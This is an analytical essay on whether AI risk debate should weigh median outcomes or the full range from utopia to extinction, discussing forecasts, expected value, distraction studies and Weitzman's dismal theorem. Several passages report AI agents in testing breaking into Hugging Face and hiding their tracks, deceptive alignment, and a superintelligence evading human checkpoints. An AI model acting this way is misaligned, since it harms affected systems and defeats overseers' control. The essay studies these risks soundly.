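# Whether the AI risk debate should focus on the middle of possible outcomes or on the full range from utopia to catastrophe

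## What the debate is about and what "the middle" means

The possible outcomes of artificial intelligence range from a world without poverty or disease to human extinction, and people who write about its risks disagree over which outcomes deserve attention. Some favor a middle focus, in which debate and policy concentrate on moderate outcomes, usually because they think those are the most likely. Others favor a full-range focus, which also gives weight to the best and worst outcomes. Writers have argued over this question for years, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

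### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that can outthink the most capable humans, and nobody has built it yet. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

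Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), gave the estimate that came to represent the whole affair. He replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hubinger's follow-up post drew less notice. In it, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*, he called the risk from present models low and said he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His estimate is therefore a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and it does not conflict with the low risk ratings that Anthropic had published for its existing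 models in August.

Coxon's thread had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that its content was hardly new. But in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Coxon could point to that attack as a warning shot. Politicians reacted quickly. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* listed a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, a similar plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States, and calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to pace development. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suspected the companies of wanting to squash smaller rivals, according to Channel 4 News' *The race to control AI*.

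Many commentators answered that talk of extinction distracts from ordinary harms. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, gave the example of the US military, which relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. Grossman also cited allegations that the insurer UnitedHealth had used an error-prone model to deny claims. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright among the neglected dangers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru was still making a similar point in a CNN interview that Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reported in December. She argued that scenarios about future autonomous machines draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque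 decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies.

The critics disagreed about why this happens. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), read the warnings as advertising, since a machine that could end the world must also be very valuable. Ball thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed journalists who never asked how Hubinger had reached his figure. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also accepted that the fear inside the companies was real, but objected that each new alarm brings the same companies more investment and power. None of these complaints settles how likely extinction is, because a warning's accuracy doesn't depend on the motives behind it. The critics agree that extinction gets too large a share of the attention, though Grossman, for one, granted that existential risk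 deserves some.

### Five worlds

To argue about proportion, people need a picture of the whole range of outcomes. A widely used one is *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), in which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five futures and gave each a whimsical name. They borrowed the format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that described five possible answers to the central open problems of complexity theory.

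In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon, and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but far short of what people once hoped. In Futurama, AI brings a change as large as the industrial revolution, remains a tool under human control, and on the whole does much good. In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology leads to mass surveillance, lost jobs, a tiny rich elite, and rulers who no longer depend on people who could refuse their orders. In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves until they are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond *Homo erectus*, and they treat humanity kindly and provide unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful systems are hostile or indifferent to humanity, and humanity dies out. The name alludes to a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

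Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They said they had focused on extreme cases, and that the world might end up as a mixture of the five or as something none of them describes. They wanted to make hidden assumptions explicit, because each world calls for different laws. AI-Fizzle needs little regulation. Futurama needs something like the trials required for new drugs, along with antitrust rules to keep it from becoming AI-Dystopia. They thought anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might be futile against Paperclipalypse.

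A reader commented under the essay that one camp worries about whether the world gets Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other about whether it gets Singularia or Paperclipalypse, so it is unsurprising that they agree on so little. This still describes the debate well, though Aaronson has since moved some way between the camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone. In his piece about the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson said that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that the least he could do was update his views.

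The five worlds do not line up neatly from good to bad. Aaronson and Barak remarked that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether the present economy is a triumph or a disgrace. AI-Dystopia's place also depends on whether it is permanent, because an existential catastrophe is usually defined as either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. An AI-Dystopia that lasted forever would probably qualify and belong beside Paperclipalypse, while one that people could someday overthrow would not.

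### Probability, median, tail and expected value

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 100%. The forecasting site Metaculus has one for the five worlds, in its question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass* (2024). By November 2025, 245 forecasters had given Futurama 30.6%, AI-Dystopia 24.4% and Singularia 19%, which left 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. The forecast is an example of spreading belief over the whole range, though nobody can check it against events yet because the question closes at the end of 2049.

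The median outcome is the one that takes the total past 50% when outcomes are ranked from best to worst and their probabilities are added in that order. Suppose someone ranks the worlds, from the best down, as Singularia, Futurama, AI-Fizzle, AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse. On the Metaculus figures the first two add up to 49.6%, so the median is AI-Fizzle (as long as the forecasters gave it at least half a percent), although Futurama is the most likely single world. Someone who dislikes upheaval and ranks AI-Fizzle above Futurama gets Futurama as the median from the same forecasts, so the median depends on values as well as probabilities.

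The tails are the improbable outcomes at either end of the range. Extinction is a tail outcome if its probability is one in a thousand. The word "tail" fits less well at Hubinger's figure of more than one in ten, and it would be plainly wrong at one in two.

An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so it takes account of how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, illustrated the idea in Arab News. Many people leave the umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, but a 10% chance that humanity dies out is a reason to stop and think, because the loss would be far greater.

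A toy example with three outcomes shows the difference from the median. In it, extinction has a value of −100, a moderate outcome +10 and utopia +100. These values are arbitrary, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of a moderate outcome | Chance of utopia | Median outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | moderate | +9 |
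| 10% | 85% | 5% | moderate | +3.5 |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | moderate | +1 |
| 55% | 10% | 35% | extinction | −19 |

When the chance of extinction doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected value falls by more than half but the median stays the same, so someone who tracks only the median would miss the change.

### Three meanings of "the middle"

People who ask for more attention to the middle may mean the median of the probability distribution over outcomes, the outcomes that are neither very good nor very bad, or the moderate opinion between two camps. The same writer often shifts between these meanings.

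The appeal to probability is clearest in The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World*, a newsletter essay from the time of the Five Worlds. It describes a button with a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone, and argues that the overwhelming majority of futures must lie somewhere between. It quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer, for whom the safest bet is always that the world will mostly carry on as it has. The conclusion follows, but only because both chances are assumed to be tiny. If utopia and extinction each had a 45% chance, only 10% would remain for everything in between, and a moderate outcome would be unlikely. It would still be the median, because the halfway point, counting up from the worst outcome, falls within that 10%. If ten percentage points moved from utopia to extinction, as in the last row of the table, the median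 outcome would be extinction, and anyone who had promised to plan for the median would have to plan for that.

Grossman, Ball and Gebru mostly have the moderate part of the scale in mind. They want attention for harms that fall short of extinction, many of which have already happened. These harms can be as serious as the bombing of a school, and "moderate" means only that far worse and far better outcomes are possible. This kind of appeal doesn't depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. Fraud and wrongly denied insurance claims would need a response even if extinction were quite likely, though this doesn't settle how much of our limited attention they should get.

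Newspaper editorials tend to recommend the middle in the sense of moderate opinion. The National's *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026) answered Coxon by placing the truth "somewhere in the middle" between those who expect AI to transform civilisation and those who expect AI to destroy it. It argued that the debate should focus on practical uses, such as a model that simulates how human cells respond to drugs. Mekelberg similarly rejected a "binary debate" between people who would discard the technology and people who would develop it without restraint.

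People can compromise between two opinions without predicting a moderate outcome. If one camp is certain of utopia and the other is certain of extinction, a listener who splits the difference will give each a 50% chance and moderate futures no chance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, predict a moderate outcome but do not offer it as a compromise. They hold the normal-technology view, on which AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and will stay under human control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

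People who favor focusing on the middle usually believe that moderate outcomes are the most likely and conclude that debate and policy should concentrate on them. A person can accept the belief and reject the conclusion. Hubinger, for instance, puts the chance of human extinction within the decade slightly above 10%, which leaves nearly 90% for futures in which humanity survives the decade, but he still thinks extinction is worth raising the alarm about. A full-range focus covers extinction, the good that AI could do, and the ordinary harms in between. Miotti, who wants governments to ban superintelligence because it could kill everyone, argues from only one end of that range. How much these positions differ in practice depends partly on whether outcomes cluster in the middle or at the ends, and forecasters disagree about that.

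## The case for concentrating on the middle

The fullest argument for a middle focus is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They set out to describe the median outcome. The essay gives no probabilities, but it makes predictions that readers can use to tell whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly, applying it to electricity and the internet, but the term excludes the idea of AI as something like a separate species, with superhuman intelligence and a will of its own. They left out military AI, saying that much of it is classified and that it needs separate study.

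### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a laboratory breakthrough can take decades to change a society.

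Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces data that improves the driving further, but progress has taken more than two decades because companies could not let unfinished cars practice freely in traffic. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors were already treating.

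Adoption and diffusion take time too. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

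In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that users, firms and governments have many chances to intervene, because AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, after a long series of steps. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A model can't remove a bank's financial controls or a drug regulator's trials by redesigning itself. They therefore rely on denying power to AI systems, however capable those become. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could do this, and they concentrate on making sure that a very powerful system's goals would not lead it to harm us.

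Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, systemic harms are "far more important" than catastrophes, because they can occur even when AI stays under control. They list entrenched discrimination, large job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. These harms come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. The Industrial Revolution similarly brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, although the machines worked as their owners intended. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (2026) extended this argument to war, which Narayanan and Kapoor had set aside. Its example was Lavender, a tool under human control that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza.

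The ranking depends on the forecast. It supports giving inequality more attention than extinction in futures where extinction is very unlikely, but it doesn't show that inequality matters more. Some items on the list, such as mass surveillance, could also become more than moderate harms if they were permanent, though Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic harms are unlikely to become that severe.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputed the forecast in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that the boldest users, rather than cautious hospitals buying prediction software, determine how quickly AI is adopted. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. On this account, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their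 own tools well. If those tools sped up AI research enough, capabilities could increase sharply before the slow process of wider adoption had begun.

One part of this argument was weakened in July 2026, when AI agents still undergoing an evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, causing harm before deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think the framework is sound. Two months earlier, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had defended it as correct "unless and until" a break such as self-improving AI occurs.

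### Distance and feedback

Moderate outcomes tend to be nearer in time than utopia or extinction, and people forecast the near future better. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), writing that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasters look further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant forecasts. Each further step that a scenario requires makes it less likely. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a scenario with two steps has an 81% chance of coming true, one with five has 59%, and one with ten has 35%.

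The same arithmetic applies to moderate scenarios, because they also need many things to go a certain way. In one such scenario, AI spreads slowly for forty years and stays under human control throughout. Someone who can't see that far ahead has reason to spread probability over a wider range of outcomes, including the extremes, and no reason to concentrate it in the middle. The argument does give a reason to work on problems that people can already describe and test remedies for. But people disagree about how far away the extremes are. Richards and colleagues wrote about extinction in the distant future, while the AI Futures Project in 2025 expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, a shorter period than many existing plans for roads and power stations cover.

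A firmer argument for focusing on the middle is that when a harm has actually happened, people can find out what caused it and change the rules. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) similarly draws on its writers' long experience of debates about nuclear power and climate change to argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies are closer at hand.

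Narayanan and Kapoor add social media as a case where feedback failed. Many people blame its recommendation algorithms for a wide range of problems, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The erosion of social trust has no particular place, time or culprit, as a car crash usually does. This is a problem for the middle focus, because most of the systemic harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list look more like social media's harms than like car crashes, and policymakers can learn much less from present harms when they are hard to see or attribute.

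Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Richards and colleagues had already answered this objection by saying there would be warning signs, which they called checkpoints. They argued that an AI system would need humans until people had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and that it could not easily kill large numbers of people until someone had given it control of weapons. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agreed that checkpoints exist but doubted those that come after a superintelligence has appeared. Such a system would by definition be better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it might get past these checkpoints, and humanity might have only one chance to respond correctly.

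Kapoor and Narayanan read the incidents of 2026 as support for their side and as evidence that dangerous behavior will appear early and on a small scale. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from causing serious harm, they hid their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely. Many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly, in which case the small warnings would stop just as the danger grew. The incidents fit both expectations, because catching agents that are bad at concealment provides little evidence about agents that are good at it.

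### Who gains from extreme stories

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates how algorithms affect people. AlgorithmWatch argues that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies because they threaten no current business model. Profits continue if AI stays controllable, and lost profits won't matter if uncontrolled AI kills everyone. A company can therefore present itself as responsible by funding research on future dangers, while it avoids answering for emotional manipulation or its data centers' water use. Answering for those might cost it money now.

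Loi and colleagues also think that extreme stories lead people to assume superintelligence is coming and ask only how to align it, instead of which AI systems society wants and who should build them. Preventing extinction looks like a neutral priority because everyone opposes extinction, but the calculations that put it first leave little room for rights, which on many moral views no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Those who make the calculations may also miss slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate and so fail to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues admit that researchers would have to establish how large this blind spot is.

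Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) went further and accused the technology companies of exploiting old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. But there are other explanations for the industry's prominence. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that executives have long dominated policy discussions in many industries, and that in tobacco and energy they did it by playing risks down. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation. This objection has become stronger since they made it in January 2025, because British and American legislators have now proposed banning superintelligence, which would threaten the companies' business model. Warnings could still benefit a large company if they led to licensing rules, because it can afford to comply and a small rival may not be able to. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,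 accuses Anthropic of seeking that advantage.

Companies' motives are a reason to discount what they say about their own products and to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, but not a reason to prefer a moderate forecast, since people have motives for believing moderate forecasts too. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular because people would like it to be true, and the critique's author admits to the same wish.

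### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think different catastrophes deserve different treatment. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They explain the term by contrasting an asteroid with nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% expressed the astronomers' uncertainty about that course, which further measurements resolved. By contrast, when an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet, so better observations today would do little to reduce it.

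A speculative risk is one that further research might show to be zero. The asteroid was a speculative risk by this definition, but nuclear war is not. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misalignment is speculative because the case for it rests on assumptions that researchers can examine. In the paperclip thought experiment, a machine takes its goal literally and works out that it could make more paperclips by seizing power and the world's resources. Real companies would first try such a machine on smaller jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the company would shut it down and redesign it. A more capable machine might behave well until it had enough power to pursue its goal openly, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an important engineering problem, and safety testers already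 look for it.

The AI expert Jerry Kaplan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in September 2026 that biological and nuclear war are real risks that people understand, but that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" (*Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*).

The AI Futures Project replied that the distinction fails for nuclear war too. Metaculus forecasters disagreed about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, with a quarter of estimates at or below 16% and a quarter at or above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. Present facts that forecasters don't know, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the nuclear estimate a great deal. A being with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war, like that of AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%.

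This shows that estimates of nuclear risk are matters of judgment as well, but I don't think it removes the distinction entirely.

Nuclear weapons exist and work, so almost nobody believes that the risk of nuclear war is zero. But people disagree about whether an AI system could ever permanently escape human control.

Still, the possibility that a risk is zero matters less than it seems to. If researchers see a 50% chance that the true risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 20%, anyone who has to decide today faces an overall risk of 10%, the same as the analyst's figure for nuclear war. This uncertainty matters only if the decision can wait, because research might then show whether the risk is zero or 20%.

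Waiting can be harmful, and the AI Futures Project uses COVID-19 as its example. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. The "growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan, extended the curve and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes very fast and that very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The base-raters had respectable evidence, since the political scientist Philip Tetlock had found that forecasts from historical frequencies often beat expert opinion. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned toward worry, and the growthers turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project concluded that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe.

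One case can't show how often alarming extrapolations come true, and the AI Futures Project itself mentioned the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But COVID-19 does show that the timing of evidence matters. The best evidence that the virus would spread through other countries came only once it had done so, when it was too late to contain it. The astronomers who tracked the asteroid YR4 had seven years and could expect better measurements long before the deadline. Whether AI is more like the virus or the asteroid depends on how quickly it could become dangerous, which the two sides already disagreed about.

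Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal of policy, alongside resilience. They never told governments to ignore speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was inferring that recommendation. Their distinction is still a reason to fund research early, and the AI Futures Project's reply still justifies counting an unproven risk at its average size until the research is done. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were reasoning in much the same way about cyberattacks, writing that nobody could yet be certain whether AI agents would help attackers more than defenders, but that the evidence already justified urgent action.

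### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The public argument heard most often for focusing on the middle is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Richards and colleagues explained that this distraction might occur because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Policies can also conflict directly. A law against releasing AI models openly might help contain a dangerous system, but it could make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

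Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment was in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

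Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

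The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the effects on those ratings, with P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once. A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect.

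| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

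Only one of the seven effects is negative. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect did not appear in the larger June study. Participants in every group of that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. These results are good evidence against the simple idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

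*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, not the effect of months of coverage. Participants can also give every risk a ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space, and a legislature that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon for one on insurance claims. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

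There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and reported that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organizations that work on it. They concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their examples show that legislators can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how many more bills on present harms would have passed without that talk.

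Figures on funding have the same weakness. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, directed to AI safety research. This funding counts as a distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and a donor chiefly interested in extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. A proper test would compare what the same donors and legislative committees did before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and would allow for the growth of AI over the same period.

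It is also unclear how much attention extinction has commanded. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, wrote that campaigns about existential risk had not kept the public mobilized for long, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon resigned ten months later, and the response to his thread shows that warnings of extinction can now reach a huge audience and move politicians, though a few months is too short a time to tell whether the interest will last.

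Richards and colleagues claimed that giving priority to existential risk may harm work on known risks, but that giving priority to known risks doesn't harm work on existential risk. Limited attention can't explain that asymmetry, because an hour spent on deepfakes is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their better reason is that work on present problems, such as AI systems that manipulate people, also reduces the more distant danger. In such cases, a government can start with present harms and lose little. When the two kinds of work compete, which should take priority depends on how much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves.

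## The case for weighing outcomes by size as well as likelihood

Expected value counts the size of outcomes as well as their likelihood, so it can lead to different priorities from planning for the median. The following forecast uses hypothetical numbers.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 10% | +100 | +10 |
| Good | 35% | +10 | +3.5 |
| Little change | 30% | 0 | 0 |
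| Bad | 20% | −10 | −2 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | −200 | −10 |

The median outcome is little change, because the two better outcomes add up to only 45%. The expected value is +1.5, and it depends mostly on the near-best future and the catastrophe. Their combined probability is 15%, but their entries in the last column are far larger than the others.

A policy that moved one percentage point of probability from "catastrophe" to "little change" would raise the expected value by 2. To gain as much by reducing ordinary harms, a government would have to move ten points from "bad" to "good", which is half the probability of the bad outcome. The ten-point shift would also raise the median from "little change" to "good", but even a policy that ruled out catastrophe would not change the median.

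Work on ordinary harms may still be the better choice for the government. If the same money could move either one percentage point of probability out of catastrophe or fifteen from bad to good, the work on ordinary harms would gain 3 and the work on catastrophe only 2. Priorities therefore depend on which shift is easier to achieve, and people know much more about how to judge that for some outcomes than for others. Officials can count wrongly denied insurance claims before and after a reform, but nobody can observe a one-point fall in the chance of extinction.

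Priorities also depend on how bad the catastrophe is. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would gain only 0.5 if its value were −50, but 20 if its value were −2,000. A gain of 20 is five times as much as the gain from turning every bad future into a good one.

### When nobody knows how bad the worst case is

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, people who can't put a limit on the worst case should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure one extra unit of consumption in a future that might contain a catastrophe.

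The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption falls toward zero. Weitzman used a standard formula in which this value is 1/C^η, where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, which he considered plausible, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The theorem also assumes that nobody knows a limit to how far consumption could fall, and that people have only a finite number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary.

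Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and everyone knows how wide the curve is. Very large falls are then so improbable that the expected loss stays finite. But if people have to estimate the width from data, they can't rule out that the true curve is wider than their estimate, so they have to average over curves of many possible widths. The average looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

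The next table shows the difference when η is 2. If y is the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the thin tail shrinks as e^(−y²/2), like a bell curve, and the fat tail shrinks as 1/y⁴. The last two columns multiply the value of an extra unit by the relative probability of a fall of that size.

| y | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × thin tail | Value × fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
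| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5% | 403 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,026 | 0.08 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 485 million | less than a trillionth | about 48,500 |

The deepest falls add almost nothing to the total if the tail is thin, but if it is fat they eventually add more and more, so the total grows without limit. Further observations make the fat tail thinner (1/y⁴⁰, say, instead of 1/y⁴), but the value of an extra unit still eventually grows faster than the tail shrinks.

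Weitzman pointed out that past data are most informative about the middle of a distribution, where most observations fall, and least informative about its tails. A forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary outcomes may therefore know very little about extreme ones. He also argued that, other things being equal, a small probability of disaster should count for more the vaguer it is, whereas critics of AI risk often treat vagueness as a reason to set a danger aside.

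Weitzman guessed at about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release. He called the figures wildly uncertain. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might have comparable worst cases, though his intuition was that climate change was the most worrying.

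William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gave the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much.

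Fat tails also produce an infinite result only if they are very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the tail was too thin, unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the records cover wars, revolutions and price shocks in which the rest of the world survived, while Weitzman was concerned with events outside past experience.

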